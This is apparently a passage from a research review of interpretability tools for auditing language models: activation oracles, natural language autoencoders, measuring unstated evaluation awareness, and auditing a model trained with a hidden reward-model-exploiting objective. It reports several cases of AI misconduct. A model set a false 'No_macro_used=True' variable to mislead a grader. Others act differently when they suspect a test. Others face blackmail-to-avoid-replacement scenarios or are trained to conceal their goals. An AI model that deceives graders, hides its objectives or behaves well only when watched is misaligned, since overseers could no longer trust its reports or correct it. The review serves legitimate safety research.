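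Niclas Luick tried giving an oracle several layers at once, with a separate block of placeholders for each. The oracle could then use properties that are clear only in an early layer as well as those that appear later. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3-4B, a six-layer oracle reached up to 76.4% average accuracy on seven classification tasks it had not trained on, over 11 percentage points above the single-layer version. Three-layer oracles reached about 72%. The largest gains were in identifying languages and telling singular from plural, where accuracy rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. These are fairly concrete properties, so the result is weak evidence that extra layers help with abstract ones. Luick also didn't test whether a single early layer would have been enough for the concrete ones.

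Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, combined several layers with new training data. They suspected that the questions about system prompts were encouraging vague answers and guesses, because the answers often couldn't be found in the activations. They replaced these with questions written by another language model, which split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. Bauer and colleagues also switched the text-prediction task from web pages to text the target had written. Predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing the text so far, whereas predicting the target's next words might require knowing what it is about to do.

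Bauer and colleagues measured the results with AObench, a set of tests where guessing scores zero. Changing only the questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and changing only the prediction text raised it to 0.274. Combining both changes with five adjacent layers and twice the injection strength raised it to 0.435. They still call the gains in capability marginal, and consider the improvements in usability more substantial because the new oracles give more specific answers and follow instructions better.

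Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles narrowly on a set of tasks about models' written reasoning. These oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never clearly beat them. A probe takes very little compute to run, so an auditor who has labelled examples of a concept gains little by training an oracle on them. The reason to use an oracle is to ask questions for which nobody has labelled examples, or which a yes-or-no label couldn't answer, such as why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning.

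### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but usually nobody knows what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

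The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One special token in this prompt has its embedding replaced by the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors, both scaled to length 1:

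loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Claude is not given the activations, so its descriptions are educated guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

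After that, the two parts train together. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of discrete words and a small change in its weights doesn't change them smoothly. For each activation, it writes several descriptions, and each gets the reward

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. In practice, the researchers used a logarithm of the error and added a penalty for straying too far from the writing style of the warm start. This penalty is the only part of the objective that requires z to be readable. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

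The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always returned this average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If always returning the average gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 in the three Claude models tested. FVE measures distance between vectors, not how much of the meaning has survived. Something important to an auditor could account for very little of the variance and be part of the 20–40% that is missing.

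The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests in which the researchers knew what the activations should contain. Some gains were small. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions.

### Changing a description to change behaviour

A good reconstruction could also come from a private code between the two parts. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

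The carrot couplet suggests that this meaning is also related to what the model does, since steering with the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. The experiment with a system prompt that rewards even numbers avoids this problem, because the edit only changed "reward" to "penalty". A random vector also had less effect than the edit. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

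In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that answer. An attribution graph, which traces the influence of SAE features on an output, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for "deception" might have wrongly concluded that the deception was planned.

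### Invented details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description of the carrot couplet that quotes a line that isn't in the text, "Wearing my white jacket". Such inventions are common, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the inventions didn't become rarer during training.

The researchers found that claims about the theme of a text are more often true than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a source that the passage never mentions, but the dynasty was correct. Claims are also more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to repeated details.

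Repeating a question also helps with oracles. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Just 19.4% of cases met this threshold, but 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 46.6% of unfiltered answers.

However, the autoencoder's checked claims were all about the text, and an auditor mainly wants to know what the model is doing with it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective doesn't ensure that claims about this are true. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The second could then be false without lowering the score, because the reconstructor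 only has to identify the activation, not its function.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the topic hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. The first result might suggest that the score rewards truth, but Šekrst and Geld take the second as a sign that it rewards closeness to the right region of activation space, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest.

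The steering results are the natural reply. Šekrst and Geld accept them but point out that the verification came from the steering experiment, which still left more than one interpretation possible. The activation edited in the even-number test might represent the model's belief about its reward or just its instructions, and steering would have had the same effect either way. They also object that independent checks are hardest to get for hidden goals and strategic deception, where these tools are most needed.

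This is a strong argument against treating a description as evidence in its own right, but a weaker one against using descriptions to decide where to look. The descriptions of the language-switching model were useful because they led the researchers to training data they could inspect, regardless of how the autoencoder had produced the descriptions.

One way to limit invented content is to train one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and have a separate model answer questions using only that reconstruction, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.59 on questions about the gist of a text and 0.62 on questions about details, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle. The best layer was the last or close to it, so this kind of tool can read at least some late activations. But 28% of the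 reconstructions were very repetitive, up from under 1% before the final stage of training. The method also aims to recover the text, which an auditor usually already has.

### Guessing from the surrounding text

An activation-to-text model can answer correctly by inferring the nearby text from the activations and then reasoning from that text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. It makes good results hard to interpret, because the answer may reveal nothing beyond what the target model has already written.

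The best reply to the text-inversion objection comes from models fine-tuned to conceal different words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to three such models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". None of the prompts contained any of these words. At the prompt tokens, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another model's at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, since the text was identical.

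Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the verbalizer activations that correspond to no text. In one test, they combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping copies. Most of the secret words appeared in descriptions of the difference, even at tokens before the user's message. The results for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" are doubtful, because the verbalizer often mentioned those words for other models too.

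These experiments show that the tools can read something that isn't in the text, but not that they usually do. Fine-tuning a model on a single secret may leave an unusually strong trace, and a passing thought in an ordinary model could be much fainter. An early-2026 test on Qwen3-32B compared identical phrases from reasoning about a complete problem and reasoning about a problem with a key fact missing. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

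Oracles do better when they can read activations from more tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the last activation, and 2.10 when it read activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of Qwen3-8B itself, which was given the whole text and asked the same question.

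### Vague answers and the wording of questions

Vague answers are hard to prove wrong and of little use to an auditor. The new training recipe raised the AObench score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement, but the score is still low.

Natural language autoencoders have a related problem. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared several methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An AI agent read each method's output and guessed the topic of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. A guess that got only the general subject right scored 2, and higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the advice. The activation difference lens in the table combines the logit lens with steering and related techniques.

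| Method | Risky financial advice | Bad medical advice | Extreme sports | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Questioning the models, no activations | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions typically opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent took the format to be the main finding. The emphasis on format probably comes from the autoencoder's warm start, whose descriptions focus on whatever helps predict the next token.

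More training can shift what the descriptions emphasise. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbalizer for naming secret words, the share of descriptions that named them rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on Qwen models that weren't used in its training. In Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. An auditor could use this approach only if they already knew what kind of secret to look for.

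Another problem with oracles is that their answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. A question can also suggest an answer. If asked whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle might answer yes because it sounds plausible, whereas an autoencoder is given no such hint.

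For yes-or-no questions, much of the sensitivity to wording comes from the oracle's threshold for answering "Yes". Bauer and colleagues tested a Qwen-based oracle on detecting sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when the target model was being sycophantic, so its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.83. Rewording the question also changed the AUC much less than the accuracy.

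### What words may leave out

Some of what a model represents may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a planted behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability tools can detect it, and a verbalizer made from a copy of that model could also be unable to describe it. The researchers haven't found this to be an obstacle in their audits so far, but an audit that relied only on descriptions would be unlikely to reveal what was missing from them. Probes and SAEs don't have this particular limitation, which is a good reason to keep using them alongside text.

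### The cost of reading every token

The autoencoders for Claude generate about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

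Auditors can save some of this by reusing an autoencoder on fine-tuned versions of the same model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that reuse worked well for most lightly fine-tuned models, although the FVE fell by about 0.3 for copies of Llama 3.3 70B on prompts related to their secrets. Reuse failed completely for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had extensive further training on code.

They can also read fewer tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four sets of transcripts, and had a language model judge which ones were about the threat, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. They then trained a simple classifier to pick promising tokens from their position and role in the conversation, without running the target model. On three of the four sets, reading the 5% of tokens it ranked highest was 95.8% as successful at finding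 the threat as reading all of them. But the classifier was trained on labelled transcripts of the same kind, in which the threat tends to appear in the same part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know what the threat is would have no such labels.

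## Measuring evaluation awareness that a model does not state

Developers usually check whether a model has recognised a test by having another language model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute showing that this can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 detected evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time.

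Asking a model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested is unreliable, because the question may lead it to combine clues that it had not connected while it was working, and a deceptive model could lie. Researchers also cannot assume that a model recognises every benchmark question as a test and every real message as real, because some users test chatbots with jailbreaks and a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Since nobody can observe what the model believed, the only way to check an internal measurement is to change something that should raise or lower the model's belief that it is being tested, and see whether the measurement changes accordingly.

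### Fifty tokens from each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then graded each description for evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description received a positive grade.

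The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test of an AI from those that only describe a task's format or subject. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions. A description that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam did not count. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

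The first manipulation compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real use. The real-use data were internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The researchers also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, which made a harder comparison because they can look like alignment evaluations.

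The method flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. The individual rates Anthropic gives include 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

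Counting a transcript as aware after one positive grade in 50 makes the result very sensitive to mistakes. If the method wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a transcript is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Errors within a transcript probably cluster, since descriptions of nearby tokens tend to repeat each other, and clustering would lower the figure. Even so, a very small error rate per token could produce a reading near 5%.

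The 97% agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions, the same formula would give false alarms in 78% of transcripts. The rates in real use are low, so the grader must wrongly flag far fewer than 3% of ordinary descriptions. The hand-graded set probably contained more borderline cases than ordinary text does.

The background rate is also uncertain, because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. An evaluation at 6% may therefore be no different from normal coding. The readings of 16% and 26% are harder to dismiss, especially because the rate on Claude.ai is below 1%.

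### When the internal reading was too low

The exception was a test of whether the model will use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

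Across the whole blackmail evaluation, however, the model stated its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. This was the only one of the 16 evaluations where stated awareness exceeded 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to sampling, because the responses are thousands of tokens long and the remark about a test is only a small part. For example, if a 3,000-token response contains a 30-token passage about being tested, 50 random tokens have only about a 39% chance of including any of that passage.

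Reading more tokens might not have solved the problem, because the researchers found no sign of awareness even in the descriptions of tokens right next to the statements. So the method can miss a suspicion while the model is expressing it. It may also miss unstated suspicions, and the transcript would not reveal those errors.

### Steering the model and rewriting the tests

For the second manipulation, the researchers computed a steering vector at every layer from the difference between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. They added these vectors at a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, which generally left its answers coherent. Steering towards awareness raised the autoencoder's reading and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations they tried, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions where the model had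 not stated any awareness.

They also reexamined transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, in which Anthropic had steered the model away from evaluation awareness on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness, stated or unstated, even without steering. On the other three, both stated awareness and the awareness measured by the autoencoder fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

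Steering is the weakest of the three checks. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the descriptions may only reflect the added vector. If so, the check shows that the autoencoder can detect this direction when someone adds it, but not that it can detect the belief when the model forms it without steering.

The third manipulation made the tests more realistic by having Claude rewrite the user's messages in eleven evaluations. The system prompts stayed the same. One GPQA question was originally a multiple-choice item about the identity of "an unknown organic compound", with four options labelled A to D. In the rewritten version, someone who has just made the compound in a lab asks which of four candidates fits the data. The reading stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough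 to be noise.

All three results fit the claim that the autoencoder tracks the model's belief, but a detector of test-like text could also produce the first and third. Benchmarks contain more such text than real conversations do, and the rewriting removes some of it. Viliana Devbunova found this confusion in ordinary probes, which classified real requests in benchmark format as tests. The grader's criteria don't rule out the same confusion in the autoencoder, because a model could recognise a question as GPQA-style and still assume a student had pasted it in. A better check would keep the text fixed and change only what the model has reason to believe about the text's purpose.

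Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the direction of the relationship established but not the calibration, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Unstated reasoning about a grader

During training, a model may reason about how its answer will be scored, which is a related kind of awareness. Anthropic found a case of this in its pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a task that prohibited them, and defined the variable `No_macro_used=True` in its script. Its written output did not mention a grader, but the autoencoder's descriptions portrayed the variable as a trick to mislead one.

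The false variable is visible in the script, so a careful reviewer could have caught the cheating without looking inside the model. The descriptions add a motive. Without them, a reviewer might take the variable for a careless leftover from an earlier attempt that did avoid macros. But this is one transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report an experiment that changed the model's belief about the grader to see whether the variable disappeared.

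They did run such an experiment on Opus 4.6, in the toy problem that rewards even numbers. The descriptions also suggested that the model suspected it was in an alignment test. But the edit from "reward" to "penalty" tested only the part of the descriptions about the reward, not the part about this suspicion.

### Linear probes and what the model says

The weakness of linear probes is their labels. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues used one training set of 203 direct questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and another that contrasts textbook questions about theory of mind with real requests to a chatbot. Neither set records whether the model believed it was being tested. A probe trained on the first could instead learn to recognise the topic of evaluation, and one trained on the second could learn to recognise textbook questions.

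Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with stated awareness on individual prompts. They ran six open models on 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, sampled three answers to each, and had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between this rating and the probe's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the probe did no better than a random direction, even at its best layer.

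This could mean that the models recognised the tests without saying so, or that the probes were measuring something else. The experiment has little power to tell these apart, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated 0. Every question also came from the same benchmark, so the models may have been about equally suspicious of all of them.

### A model trained to mark its suspicions

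Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a label for evaluation awareness that a model does not state. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on reasoning that another model had edited, which taught it to stop discussing evaluations or the sign while thinking. The resulting model organism rarely states its awareness but marks it with § in its answer.

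How often the organism uses the sign depends strongly on what it is told. With a system prompt identifying it as an X100 model, it used the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions. When the prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate dropped to 0.1%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. The questions stayed the same in each comparison, so the sign can't just be a response to their format.

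Without such a statement, though, the organism mostly responds to questions that look like an exam. It used the sign more often on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked on a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often where the original had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). It also used the sign more often on messages from real users, at 14.8%, than on HarmBench. The sign is a poor label for suspicion of a safety test, the kind of suspicion that matters most to an alignment auditor.

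The researchers then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from activations before it appeared: ten linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian Lens. The Jacobian Lens approximates the effect of the remaining layers and converts an activation into scores for words about evaluation or deployment. The researchers built every tool on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each kind, at a token just before the model starts to reason.

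| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user messages) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH scores are weak evidence because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. On Triggers, all three tools scored close to chance. The medians are also somewhat inflated because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of several versions after seeing the scores.

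Probes built from contrasting prompts, like those of Nguyen and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues, did about as well as guessing, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. But steering with one of these directions raised how often the model used the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way cut it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore reliably change a model's behaviour and still be nearly useless for detecting when the model is suspicious. This is another reason not to rely on the steering check in the Opus 4.6 study.

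Donnelly and colleagues did not test a natural language autoencoder, so their results don't directly contradict that study. They also trained only one model organism, and a model that has learned to signal its awareness may represent that awareness differently from an ordinary model. Still, theirs is the only one of these studies that scores tools against a label for each prompt, and none of the tools they tested was reliable.

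### Internal measurements in system cards

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in system cards. In 2026, Anthropic started to include estimates of evaluation awareness from inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out in April. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, internal analysis found that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. The summary also gives a breakdown by turn:

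| Awareness in the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Internal signs ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the internal method clearly detected it in only 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 27%, of those. In the remaining turns, the rate of clear detection was 6.5 ÷ 98.9, or about 7%. The two measures are therefore related, but the internal method missed most of the stated cases, as it did in the blackmail test. If it misses unstated awareness as often, 6.5% is an underestimate. False alarms would inflate the figure, but the breakdown does not show how many there were.

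The rates of about 7% of turns and 29% of transcripts can be consistent, because a transcript has several turns. With five independent turns, the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.932⁵ ≈ 30%. A longer audit will therefore tend to produce a higher rate per transcript, even if evaluation awareness is no more likely on any given turn.

Trends differ between models in the cards from June. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized", as they had been for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models.

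By November, Anthropic was using a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or above means the internal evidence links the awareness to a specific choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or above was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

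These figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model merely considered the possibility of a test. Mythos 5.2 also wasn't necessarily unaware in the other 57%, because those include scores from 2 to 5. cheema criticises the card for unclear wording and incomplete results, and for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The second criticism is more serious. A score of 6 implies that awareness influenced a choice, but it comes from a judge's interpretation of internal evidence. Researchers would need an intervention to show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

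### What awareness does to behaviour

In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The system card, quoted in thezvi's review *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and misuse, while most other evaluations changed little. This might mean that Opus 4.6 would be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. But Anthropic offers another explanation, that wondering whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. In that case, suppressing the awareness would also weaken a safeguard that works in real conversations.

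Two studies from November 2026 changed what models were told rather than altering their activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment.

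*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports on work at OpenAI that compared six models in agent safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false one changed the rate in the opposite direction.

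The added line in peralice's experiment both announced a benchmark and stated what it measured. The line's large effect on Fable 5.2 may therefore come from the stated purpose. If so, an auditor needs to know whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for. A probe that separates tests from real use can't reveal the suspected purpose, but a description in words might. In the blackmail test, for instance, the autoencoder's description mentioned an attempt at manipulation, which is a guess about the scenario's purpose.

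## Auditing models with planted hidden objectives

Researchers can check an audit's findings against a goal they planted themselves, unlike a model's belief that it is in a test, which nobody can check directly. The best-studied case is the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases in its reward model. Human researchers and AI agents have tried to work out what is wrong with it. Its strange habits are easy to notice, but the reason behind them is hard to find without access to the documents that taught it to the model.

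### Fifty-two invented biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises how Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues built this model organism. They needed to be sure its behaviour came from a goal, because a model that puts chocolate in every recipe might just have picked up the habit from its training examples.

The researchers therefore invented 52 errors that reward models might make. A chatbot with information about these errors could use them during training to get high scores for bad answers. Some of the errors are harmless, like the preference for chocolate. Others could hurt people, such as giving lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

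The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fabricated paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that presented the 52 biases as established facts about all reward models. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them. With only this training, the model would readily say that it was aiming for a high score, so they also trained it never to give its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

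The researchers used the five remaining biases to test whether the model had learned the goal. The model exploited them too, along with new errors described to it only at test time. Nothing connects these behaviours except the model's belief that reward models like them, so a set of trained habits can't explain the result. The researchers concluded that the model had a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

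### Four teams and one model

Four teams of researchers then audited the model without knowing how it had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team got no training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer attributed the behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the 52 biases.

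Three teams succeeded, and the team without access to the training data failed. The successful teams all found the very small part of the data that described the biases. They could then read the list there or ask the model to describe the subject in full.

Auditors had already found some strong hints through ordinary questioning. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with the opening of a hidden scratchpad, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. It also revealed more when writing the user's side of a conversation, because it had been trained to hide its objective only on the assistant's side.

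The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that responded to training documents about reward-model biases. This looked like a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding.

A simpler explanation was that the sentence and the planted documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so a tool that matched texts by meaning could have connected them. Marks and colleagues tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same sentence as the query, semantic search found the documents equally well, without access to the model's activations.

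Search failed when the auditor started instead from one of the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Searching with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, the active SAE features included some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Tracing a habit to its cause in this way is better evidence for sparse features than the 90-minute win. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from who won, because there were only four teams.

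### Replacing the auditors with agents

A human team can't usefully audit the same model twice, because it knows the answer after the first attempt. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with a language model agent that could chat with the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used a separate process to combine their findings.

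That increase doesn't require any agent to have become a better investigator. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 43%

Picking out the correct report is the hard part, because an auditor of a real model has no known answer to check against. The researchers warn that they used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

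Bricken, Wang and colleagues found that winning the auditing game required both interpretability tools and semantic search. But the value of one interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the audited model's own data, including the planted documents, but failed with one whose training text lacked those documents.

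This might mean that the SAE was only a complicated way of searching for the documents, or that a dictionary learns no feature for a concept its training text rarely mentions. Either would be a problem in a real audit, where there may be no document that states the goal. A model could piece a goal together from hints scattered across many texts, and then a search of those texts, or a dictionary trained on them, would have no single obvious thing to find.

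### The same game without the planted documents

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit using an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, both trained on generic text and never on the planted documents. They applied both tools to the same layer, just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found the planted concept. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original game.

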